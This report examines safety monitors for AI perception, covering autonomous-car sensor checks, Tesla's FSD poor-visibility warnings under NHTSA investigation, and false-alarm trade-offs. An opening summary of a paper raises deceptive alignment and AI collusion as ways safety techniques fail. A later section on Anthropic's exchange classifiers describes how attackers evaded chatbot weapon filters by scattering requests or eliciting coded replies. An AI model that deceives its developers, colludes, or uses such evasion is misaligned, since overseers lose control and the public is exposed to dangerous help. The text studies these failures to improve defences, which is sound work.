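One paper assesses seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. These include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and deceptive alignment that starts early in training, where a model pretends to share its developers' goals.

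Three techniques that need few resources to use with current models share most of their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail under the same five conditions, including the two described above. Training on AI ratings and using a weaker supervisor could also fail if AI systems collude. Much of the overlap arises because all three adjust a model after the same kind of initial training and depend on someone being able to judge its answers.

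Debate and representation engineering may be more complementary. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a model's internal activity. It doesn't depend on honest debaters, but an already deceptive model might be able to evade it. Both could still fail if a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training, a problem that affects six of the seven techniques.

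Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They identify conditions under which techniques might fail together but don't estimate the probability of any of them, so their analysis can't provide a joint failure rate. Some of their judgements are also unsettled. Their summary table lists no weakness to deception or collusion for a technique in which people repeatedly break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, but their text describes both as possible problems.

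## Can a system notice that its own perception has failed?

A perception monitor checks whether a system's description of a situation is reliable. It can often detect fog in front of a camera, or two sensors that disagree. It has much more trouble with a clear image that the classifier gets wrong, because nothing about the image looks unusual. Perception failures are also rare, so even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. That gives engineers a reason to delay its alarms or make them less noticeable.

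### Poor images, strange images and ordinary mistakes

Degraded input contains less information than usual, for example because low sun washes out part of a camera image, fog hides everything beyond 40 metres, or mud covers the lens. The image shows signs of this, such as large white areas or a lack of sharp edges. A monitor can measure these signs without identifying any objects.

Unfamiliar input, such as an overturned truck in bright daylight, may be clear but unlike the data the classifier learned from. A monitor can try to detect that the scene is unusual, even if it can't determine the right label.

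The hardest failure to notice is a confident error on input that looks normal. In the braking example, the van that pulled out was a common type and in plain view, but the perception system labelled it as parked. To catch that error, a monitor must compare the label with something else, such as data from another sensor or the van's position a moment later.

Text classifiers fail in similar ways. A scanned letter may be too blurred to read, or a message may be in Amharic when the classifier was trained mainly on English. A classifier can also mistake an anti-vaccine group for a real dinner party if the group calls itself one.

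A classifier's mistake can also cause its monitor to fail. If fog hides a pedestrian, the classifier may confidently report an empty road. A monitor that acts only when the classifier is uncertain will then do nothing. To catch the error, the monitor has to detect the fog itself.

### Tesla's warning for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone and added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This system is meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

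In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD after four reported crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to such conditions. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had focused on the warning system. Its summary that month, under the same title, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

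The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* that a Tesla using FSD struck a 71-year-old woman in sun glare after she had got out to help direct traffic following an earlier accident. Tesla later settled her family's lawsuit on undisclosed terms.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, seven months after that crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying it might have prevented them, and Tesla presumably found no benefit in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

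In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The car therefore failed to detect the obstacle and to give the driver enough warning in the same conditions, as you would expect if both functions depend on the same images.

The warning system also appears to rely on trained classifiers, which can have blind spots of their own. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks about two components called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency wants their error counts and thresholds, and how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust their training data contains.

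An alert just before impact is of little use. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s², as in the earlier example, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning. The car covers 30 metres before the driver reacts and another 28.6 metres while braking, for a total of nearly 59 metres. If the cameras can detect objects only within 40 metres, a warning triggered by an obstacle comes too late for the car to stop, but one triggered by the fog itself can come before any obstacle appears. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

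In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last step before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. It estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and it is also examining six more recent incidents. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the 24 requests in the July letter, including those on crash data and false alarms. As of early December, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case.

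As with the crashes and recalls described earlier, these nine cases don't show how often the warning fails. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

### Tesla's case for cameras

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar makes the car less safe. He wrote in private messages that cameras had become so good that adding radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is very critical of Tesla, says such radar did exist. Competitors and many experts also doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough in poor visibility, according to The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026).

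In a July letter, NHTSA asked for the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but its contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence for that inference.

Tesla also says it has improved its cameras. On an April 2025 earnings call, it said a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. It gave NHTSA a presentation on this in July 2025, but its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep the details secret, so outsiders can't check the claim. Even if the method solves glare, it may not help much with thick fog or dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

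In Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance, and tells drivers to stay alert. Yet NHTSA's letter lists a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Musk claiming that it "can operate in all conditions".

### Comparing one sensor with another

In a car with several kinds of sensor, a monitor can compare what each one detects. *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, by Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), sets out a general method for doing this:

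1. Each component produces its own output, such as a list of obstacles from the camera and another from lidar.
2. The monitor runs a set of tests. Some compare two outputs, for example by checking whether the camera and lidar report the same obstacles.
3. Other tests examine a single component. A program that estimates the car's own motion from camera images, for instance, has to follow enough visual features from frame to frame.
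4. The monitor arranges the tests in a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the components it involves.
5. From the pattern of passed and failed tests, it works out which components are probably faulty.

A camera-only car can still test individual components. In thick fog, a motion-tracking program would probably find fewer features to follow, which would reveal the problem even if the object classifier still reported high confidence.

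Diagnostic graphs come from research on multiprocessor computers that goes back to the late 1960s. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) applied them to automated cars. If two components disagree, at least one must be faulty, but both may be wrong even when they agree. Different combinations of faults can also produce the same test results.

Suppose that lidar and radar both report an obstacle and the camera does not. Either the camera has missed it, or the other two are both wrong. If each sensor is wrong once in 1,000 frames and their errors are independent, a camera fault is about 1,000 times as likely as a double fault. But if heavy spray makes lidar and radar fail together once in 10,000 frames, a camera fault is only about 10 times as likely. Assuming independence can therefore make a diagnosis overconfident, just as it does when miss rates are multiplied.

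With only two sensors, the monitor can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. If all the sensors miss an obstacle, every comparison test passes. (The next section examines how much a second set of sensors helps.)

### Checking whether the story makes sense over time

A monitor can also compare a component's current output with its earlier output, because real objects don't change position instantly and rarely disappear in open view.

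Suppose perception places a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, walking at 1.5 m/s. A tenth of a second later, she should have moved about 15 centimetres. If perception now places her 3 metres to the left, she would have had to move at 30 m/s, so at least one of the two positions is wrong, or the software has confused two people. If she vanishes and nothing has moved in front of her, the monitor can treat the space as possibly still occupied and keep her last position for a while.

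Checks like these might have helped in Tempe. A monitor that compared the paths Uber's software predicted for the woman with where she actually went would have found a mismatch well over 1.5 seconds before the crash. It would also have reacted to many harmless objects, because labels often change from moment to moment and road users often don't move as software predicts.

These checks can't reveal an error that is consistent over time. If perception never detects a pedestrian, there is no track to break off. If it consistently misidentifies a stationary object as a parked van outside the lane, the van's position and speed are plausible.

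### Detecting unfamiliar input

To detect unfamiliar input, engineers usually compare each new image with the classifier's training data. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because a small change in lighting alters nearly all of them. A common alternative uses the numbers that the network computes internally while processing an image:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record these numbers for each.
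2. They calculate which combinations of numbers are typical.
3. When the car is driving, the monitor measures how far each new image is from the typical range.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm. Engineers might set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images exceed it.

An overturned truck may well produce an unusual combination. But the network may also discard the detail that makes a scene different, as the model in the maze experiment discarded the block's position. A monitor that used only that model's summary would have had the same blind spot as the filter.

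A classifier can be right about an unusual image. A car may pass a building covered in bright murals and still detect every pedestrian ahead. An alarm that flagged the image as unusual would be correct, but it would be useless as a warning of danger.

The table compares these monitors, assuming that each works reasonably well.

| Monitor | Degraded input | Unfamiliar input | Confident error on normal-looking input |
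|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality check | Usually detects it | Rarely detects it | Does not detect it |
| Comparison between sensors | Detects it if another sensor still works | Detects it if another sensor gets it right | Detects it if another sensor gets it right |
| Check over time | Detects flickering or vanishing objects | Detects unstable labels or positions | Detects it only if the error changes or conflicts with the motion |
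| Unfamiliar-input detector | Often detects it | Often detects it | Rarely detects it |

### SPARQ: does the missed object matter?

Even a correct alarm may not require action, since not every missed object affects safety. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a car can't make an emergency manoeuvre for every perception error, and they built a neural network called SPARQ to estimate which errors make the current plan unsafe.

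SPARQ does not find the missed object by itself. A separate perception monitor first has to report roughly where the object is and how it is moving. The researchers trained SPARQ on driving data recorded in Las Vegas:

1. They took a recorded scene and usually removed a road user from it, to imitate a perception failure. In some scenes they instead added an extra road user that perception had supposedly missed.
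2. A planner proposed paths using only the incomplete scene.
3. A rule-based program scored each path against the complete scene. Avoiding collisions counted most, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit.
4. SPARQ learned to predict the score category from the incomplete scene, the proposed path and the report of the missing object.

The slow work of constructing possible scenes and scoring paths happens during training. In use, SPARQ can assess about 256 paths in 0.024 seconds. If the planner's choice is unsafe, SPARQ picks a better one. In one test scene, with a kerb on one side and another vehicle on the other, it found no fully safe path and chose to leave the road to avoid a collision.

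SPARQ flagged 92% of the most dangerous plans, and 72% of those flags were correct. The comparison method assumed that the missed vehicle could go anywhere its steering and acceleration allow. It flagged 99% of the dangerous plans, but only 30% of its flags were correct. It was so cautious that it sometimes rejected every plan except stopping.

The tests used recorded scenes, and the monitor's report was always right. A real monitor would sometimes report the wrong position, miss the failure or report an object that didn't exist. Without any such report, SPARQ still filtered out 96% of the planner's unsafe plans when perception had not failed. The researchers want to make it more robust to unfamiliar places and driving styles.

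### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose perception fails in one frame in 100,000. A monitor catches 99% of those failures and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of the other frames. These figures are invented, but they describe a very good monitor. Over 100 million frames, it would produce:

| Perception | Frames | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Worked | 99,999,000 | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |
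| Total | 100,000,000 | 100,989 | 99,899,011 |

Only 990 of the 100,989 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. In general, if perception fails in a share f of frames, and the monitor catches a share c of failures and raises false alarms in a share a of good frames, then:

share of alarms that are real = fc / (fc + (1 − f)a)

At 10 frames a second, this monitor would raise 36 false alarms an hour, compared with about one real alarm every 2.8 hours. Catching every failure instead of 99% of them would hardly change that ratio. For half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

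Designers could require an alarm in three consecutive frames before the system responds. If false alarms were independent, that would eliminate almost all of them. But glare or a strange building can cause false alarms for several seconds, so the benefit is usually much smaller. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres.

Adding SPARQ would reduce the number of needless reactions, but it might not increase the share of reactions that are justified. If one in ten reported objects would affect the plan, whether the report is true or false, the car would react to about 10,100 of the 100,989 alarms, and only about 99 of the alarms it reacted to would be real.

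The proportion of alarms that are real depends heavily on the conditions. If fog makes perception fail in one frame in 100, the same monitor would raise 99 real alarms and about 10 false ones in every 10,000 frames, so 91% would be real. Fog might also increase the false-alarm rate, but an alarm in poor visibility is still much more likely to be right than one on a clear day. The overall rarity of perception failures is therefore a poor excuse for failing to warn in glare, fog or dust, as in the Tesla crashes.

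### The pressure to soften alarms

A driver who gets 36 false warnings an hour will probably start to ignore them, and a car that brakes hard that often is a hazard. Engineers can raise the threshold, make the monitor wait longer or make the warning less intrusive. These changes can make the system more pleasant to use, but they can also make a real failure more dangerous. Uber added a one-second delay before emergency braking because of the same worry about false alarms.

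In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA's letter doesn't give a reason, and false alarms are only one possible explanation. The agency has asked for any studies of how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to respond. It also asks whether drivers can dismiss visibility alerts, which updates Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether each update changed the number of missed hazards.

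False alarms can also lead regulators to investigate carmakers. On the day it sent this letter, NHTSA closed a separate 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

A quiet alert works only if the driver is already paying attention. In a 2025 message to Tesla, Topka contrasted the company's manuals, which require constant attention, with public statements about reducing the need for it and having fewer "nags". If drivers take such statements seriously, they may miss a silent yellow message.

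The car could instead respond to uncertain alarms in a way that does little harm when they are false. If one alarm in a hundred is real, a response is worthwhile only if it does at least about a hundred times as much good in a real failure as harm in a false alarm. Hard braking may not meet that standard. But slowing from 20 to 18 m/s for five seconds after each alarm would shorten the car's stopping distance during that time from 38.6 to 32.1 metres, assuming a half-second reaction time. Each false alarm would delay the car by about half a second, so 36 of them would add only 18 seconds to an hour's drive.

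## Does it help to give the filter its own view of the situation?

A filter can avoid inheriting some of the main classifier's errors if it has an independent channel, a second route from raw sensor or source data that bypasses that classifier. In the openpilot simulations described earlier, independent data made emergency braking far more effective against false distances, but that data was always right. In a real car, a second source also makes mistakes, sometimes at the same time as the main system.

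The second channel can be fairly simple because a car can often avoid a collision without identifying what is in its way.

### The doer and the checker

In a doer/checker design, one system drives and another decides whether each planned path may go ahead. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, describe a version for automated cars:

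1. The doer processes its sensor data, works out where the car can go and plans a path.
2. The checker processes sensor data separately, with simpler software, and marks out the free space where the car could drive without hitting anything.
3. A comparison step tests whether the whole path lies inside the checker's free space.
4. If it does, the car follows the path. If not, the checker withholds it and a backup system takes over.

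The checker's simplicity makes it less precise. It may draw a larger outline around a parked car than the doer does, and then reject a safe path. If the self-driving car then brakes hard, the driver behind may run into it.

Mehmed and colleagues reduce these false stops by sending the checker's free space to the doer, which then plans only within the area that both consider free. The car may take wider detours, but its paths should pass the check. The exchange is also fairly safe, because a working doer will still avoid an occupied area that the checker wrongly marks as free. The researchers proved with model-checking software that the design removes false rejections, assuming that at most one part fails at a time. They left missed dangers for other measures to handle, so the proof doesn't cover an obstacle that both systems overlook.

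Törngren and colleagues prefer a simpler supervisor to a second complete driving system. They point out that with two complete systems, engineers would still have to show that each is safe, and the car would need a way to choose between them when they disagree. Even a simpler supervisor has to do more than brake, because stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel can be dangerous. It may need to steer the car to the roadside.

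### Perception Simplex

The lidar check in Perception Simplex, a design by Bansal and colleagues, has limits that engineers can calculate in advance. It compares successive laser returns, starting from the nearest point on the road and moving outwards. The line from one return to the next is almost level on a flat road but suddenly becomes steep at an obstacle, so the software marks an obstacle where the angle changes by more than 10 degrees.

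Because this rule involves no training data, engineers can use the sensor's height and beam angles to calculate the smallest obstacle it will detect at each distance. For the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, that obstacle is less than half a metre tall anywhere within the sensor's 75-metre range, provided the beams return properly.

The car brakes if the lidar check finds an obstacle that the main neural network missed and that the car could hit before stopping.

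Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar check on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data, with 7,565 sightings of objects that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the check had missed none of them. In 153 cases the box in the labelled data was too large or in the wrong place, and in the other 10 the software had split one vehicle into two. The result is good, but it is weaker evidence than 7,565 separate tests would be, because the same object can appear in many successive frames. For example, all 10 split detections were of the same vehicle.

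The calculated detection range also gives a speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle:

safe speed = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's braking rate, L is the system's delay, and D is the distance available for stopping. In the researchers' simulation, which used a coarser lidar, the safe speed was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), corresponding to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The researchers then hid a stationary vehicle from the main system and varied the car's speed and distance. Below the safe speed, the car did as well as one that had braked from the start of the run, but above that speed it had more collisions than the early-braking car.

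Fog greatly reduces this protection. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts lidar range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In haze, the simulated lidar's range would fall from 100 metres to 10, limiting the safe speed to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, it would fall to 1 metre, so the beams would not reach the road, which the method needs as its starting point.

Perception Simplex also acts only on obstacles that the main system has not detected. In Tempe, Uber's software had detected the woman but mispredicted her path, so this design would probably not have braked for her. The restriction is deliberate, and Bansal and colleagues explain it with the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Once the main system detects the deer, the safety layer gives back control, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving or braking might cause a worse crash and the safety layer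 can't judge whether it would.

The check takes little computing power. Its algorithm can process a scan of about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer. But the car needs a lidar, and brief false detections cause some extra braking.

### Making the main system supply evidence

The checker proposed by Guajardo and colleagues doesn't interpret sensor data. Instead, the main system has to submit a certificate, a set of lidar points grouped into objects, to support its reading of the scene. Each point can carry a digital signature so that the main system can't invent it. The checker runs five tests:

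- The points in each object lie close enough together to belong to one thing.
- They move at compatible speeds.
- Every cell of a grid in front of the car contains at least one point.
- Points labelled as road are at road height.
- No object is within the car's stopping distance, given how fast both are moving.

The grid test makes it harder for the main system to omit an object. If it overlooks a truck and submits none of the truck's points, it will leave empty cells and fail the test. An object smaller than a cell might still go unnoticed if another point fills that cell.

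The checker needs information about which points are road, but not about whether an object is a bicycle or a bus. In a simulated scene based on the Tempe crash, the main system had grouped the points correctly, and the checker found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking. Unlike Perception Simplex, the checker can therefore reject a plan even when the main system has detected the obstacle.

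Guajardo and colleagues describe four simulated scenes and report no error rates, so their work shows only that the idea is feasible. The checks can fail even when nothing is wrong if a surface is almost edge-on to the laser, because neighbouring points then lie far apart. They also don't allow for sensor noise or missing readings, both of which could cause more false stops on a real road.

### Intel's lidar monitor

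*Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a monitor developed at Intel improves a neural object detector. The monitor always keeps lidar points that are clearly above the road and low enough for the car to hit. For ambiguous points, it also uses two neural networks, one for lidar and one for camera images. These networks can add points to the list of obstacles but can't remove the clear ones.

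The test used recorded drives with 3,046 objects near enough to matter. The detector reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which the researchers varied.

| Detector's threshold | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor | False alarms, detector alone | False alarms with monitor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 | 224 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 115 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 85 |
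| 0.5 | 90 | 4 | 9 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 4 | 0 | 58 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the detector alone missed a cyclist in plain view. With the monitor, the only misses were four vehicles, each largely hidden behind a nearer one that the monitor did detect.

The monitor also missed four objects on its own, so adding the detector didn't help detect any of them. Either the detector missed the same four, or the monitor rejected its detections, which it can do when its own data doesn't support them. Both systems relied on the same lidar, and Buerkle and colleagues recommend adding other types of sensor to guard against its failure.

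Such a monitor is also hard to keep simple. With only the height rule at its most sensitive setting, the monitor missed 4 objects but raised 539 false alarms. A stricter setting cut the false alarms to 41 but missed 15 objects. Adding the neural networks to the stricter rule brought the misses back to 4, with 59 false alarms. Detecting those 11 extra objects therefore depended on learned components, which engineers can't verify in the same way as a height rule.

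Overhanging branches and spray from other vehicles caused some of the false alarms. Others came from map errors that made roadside plants appear to be on the road.

### When the channels disagree

Suppose two channels each miss 1% of obstacles and each report a false obstacle in 0.1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles, but false stops double to about 0.2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both channels report one, false stops almost disappear, but it misses about 2% of obstacles, which is worse than either channel alone.

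*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a strict monitor that compares the objects detected by camera and by lidar within a zone around the car. The zone depends on the car's speed and steering. The monitor requires at least two data sources to detect every object in that zone consistently, so an error by either can trigger an alarm.

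With three channels, the car can follow the majority, which reduces both kinds of error. But there is no majority if one channel proposes turning left, another turning right and the third going straight. For such cases, Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses an arrangement called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Primary proposes a path and the Guardian checks whether it is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car uses the Fallback's path.

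Mobileye presents a theorem that if the Primary, Guardian and Fallback each fail with probability at most ε, and their failures are independent, the whole system fails with probability on the order of ε², because any failure takes at least two mistakes. Either the Guardian accepts a bad path from the Primary, or the car switches to a bad Fallback path after an error by the Primary or the Guardian. If ε is 0.001, the total probability is at most about 3 in a million, but only if the failures really are independent.

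### The argument for testing each channel separately

Independence would also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from a human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They assume society will want automated cars to be a thousand times safer, with one per billion hours. Showing this rate by driving would take more than a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after a change to the planning software.

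For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. Suppose each subsystem misses a dangerous object once in 32,000 hours. If their misses are independent, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule from the section on multiplying failure rates, testing one subsystem to the 32,000-hour level takes about 95,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly estimate that roughly 100,000 hours of data are needed.

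The authors worked at Mobileye, which built its cars around this idea. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one subsystem that can drive using cameras alone and another that can drive using radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings, whereas many other companies combine the sensor data first and build a single model. Mobileye says its approach needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of hundreds of millions. Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy* makes the same comparison with "millions". Mobileye says the separation also lets the car continue on one subsystem if the other fails.

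The savings in testing depend almost entirely on the two subsystems failing independently. Suppose that 1% of each subsystem's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray. The two would then fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows. To meet the target, shared causes would have to account for fewer than one miss in 32,000. A 95,000-hour test can't establish that shared causes are so rare, because it would contain only about three misses by each subsystem.

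Multiplying the two subsystems' hourly miss rates can overestimate how often both miss at once, because two independent misses in the same hour may be many minutes apart. That margin doesn't cover shared causes, which can make both subsystems fail at the same moment.

A company can learn a lot about each subsystem's errors by recording when the two disagree in ordinary driving. But these records leave out the cases that matter most for the argument, where both subsystems miss the same thing and so don't disagree.

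Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) acknowledge in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that how safe is safe enough also remains unsettled. A less demanding safety target would need less data, but shared causes of failure could still make the pair much less reliable than their separate tests suggest.

### What separate channels still share

Giving the filter a different type of sensor helps, even if it doesn't fully separate the filter's errors from the classifier's. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, but fog and spray can impair cameras and lidar together.

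Both channels may also place objects on the same map. If the map omits a road edge, as it did when a Waymo car hit a utility pole, both can make the same error about where the road ends. If the same people label the camera images and the lidar scans used for training, a mistake in the labeling instructions can affect both channels.

The definition of a hazard is also usually shared. Under the rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, a car approaching a crossing on a green light may proceed as if a pedestrian waiting at the red light will stay on the pavement. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not at fault under the rules. Even if two perfect sensing systems both detected her waiting, the rules would still allow the car to approach at normal speed. The rule is defensible because traffic could hardly move without it, but a second sensor doesn't correct it when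 it is wrong.

A check for solid obstacles would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the closed freeway lanes either, because there was nothing solid between the cones.

And an independent channel has to be switched on, unlike the Volvo's factory braking in Tempe.

Cost limits how much separation is practical. Mobileye's design needs two sets of sensors and enough computing power to run two models of the surroundings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that expensive sensors and computers could keep automated cars from reaching the mass market.

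### How a better driver can make its monitor less useful

Even when a monitor has its own sensors, its value depends on the mistakes of the system it checks. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a monitor using lidar and conventional software applied emergency braking when a crash was near.

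The researchers saved five versions of the network as its training progressed. They ran each on 2,400 trips without the monitor, then replayed every crash with the monitor active for the last two seconds. The monitor itself never changed. These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Version of the driver | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
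|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, version 5 was by far the best version, with 42% fewer crashes than version 2. With the monitor on, it crashed slightly more often than version 2. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, version 5 had 26% fewer crashes than version 2 when both ran without the monitor, and 18% more when both ran with it.

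This could happen because training had mostly eliminated the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent. The remaining crashes were harder for it to stop.

An engineer who measured the monitor's success rate with version 2 and assumed it still applied to version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the driver and the monitor together whenever the driver changes. That removes much of the saving from testing them separately.

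The simulated car was far worse than any real one, crashing every few kilometres even at its best, and the researchers don't claim their numbers apply to commercial vehicles. Their result shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. The monitor still helped every version, though the replays couldn't show crashes caused by its false alarms.

### Screens that read the whole exchange

Developers can give a chatbot's safety filter more of the original text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model reply in coded language that looked innocent without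 the prompt.

The new "exchange classifier" evaluates the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Two replies with the same wording can now get different verdicts if the prompts differ. At first this required 50% more computing than the older system, because a larger model had to process the replies.

Anthropic then reduced the amount of computing needed by using a cascade. In the final version, a probe reads the main model's internal activity during every exchange, which takes almost no extra computing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

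| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could easily be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for testers changed between some of the tests. Still, the exchange classifier closes a gap that the older design could not, and testers found serious vulnerabilities at a lower rate in all three newer systems.

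No tester found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Testers in the paid programme found no such attack on the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The probe also gives the system a partly separate view. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Similarly, the text rules in an earlier section caught actions that several language-model judges had missed. The probe probably helps because a model has to interpret a disguised request to answer it, so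 its internal activity may reveal a meaning that the text hides.

The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did, which is one reason to have a classifier check whatever the probe flags. But as in any cascade, the classifier can't catch what the probe misses.

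## Can a filter be built to tolerate errors in its inputs?

A filter can tolerate errors in its inputs if the size of those errors has a known limit, as with the range error in the braking example. Calculating the margin needed to cover that limit is fairly standard, but finding a limit that holds is hard. For learned perception, engineers usually have to estimate the limit from data, and the estimate can become wrong when conditions change.

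### Control barrier functions

Many robot filters use a control barrier function. This is a number, h(x), calculated from the system's state x, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows an action only if h will not fall too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

In the simplest version, α is a positive constant. The rule allows h to fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero, and h may not fall at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the rule therefore stays safe. If the planned action violates the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it.

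The car from the braking example travels at 20 m/s, can brake at up to 7 m/s², and needs about 28.6 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. Here h is the gap to a stationary obstacle minus this stopping distance, and α is 1 per second. At a gap of 40 metres, h is 11.4 metres, so it may fall by at most 11.4 metres per second.

If the car holds its speed, h falls by 20 metres per second, which breaks the rule. Braking at u m/s² shortens the stopping distance by 20u/7 metres per second, so the rule requires:

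20 − 20u/7 ≤ 11.4, which gives u ≥ 3.0

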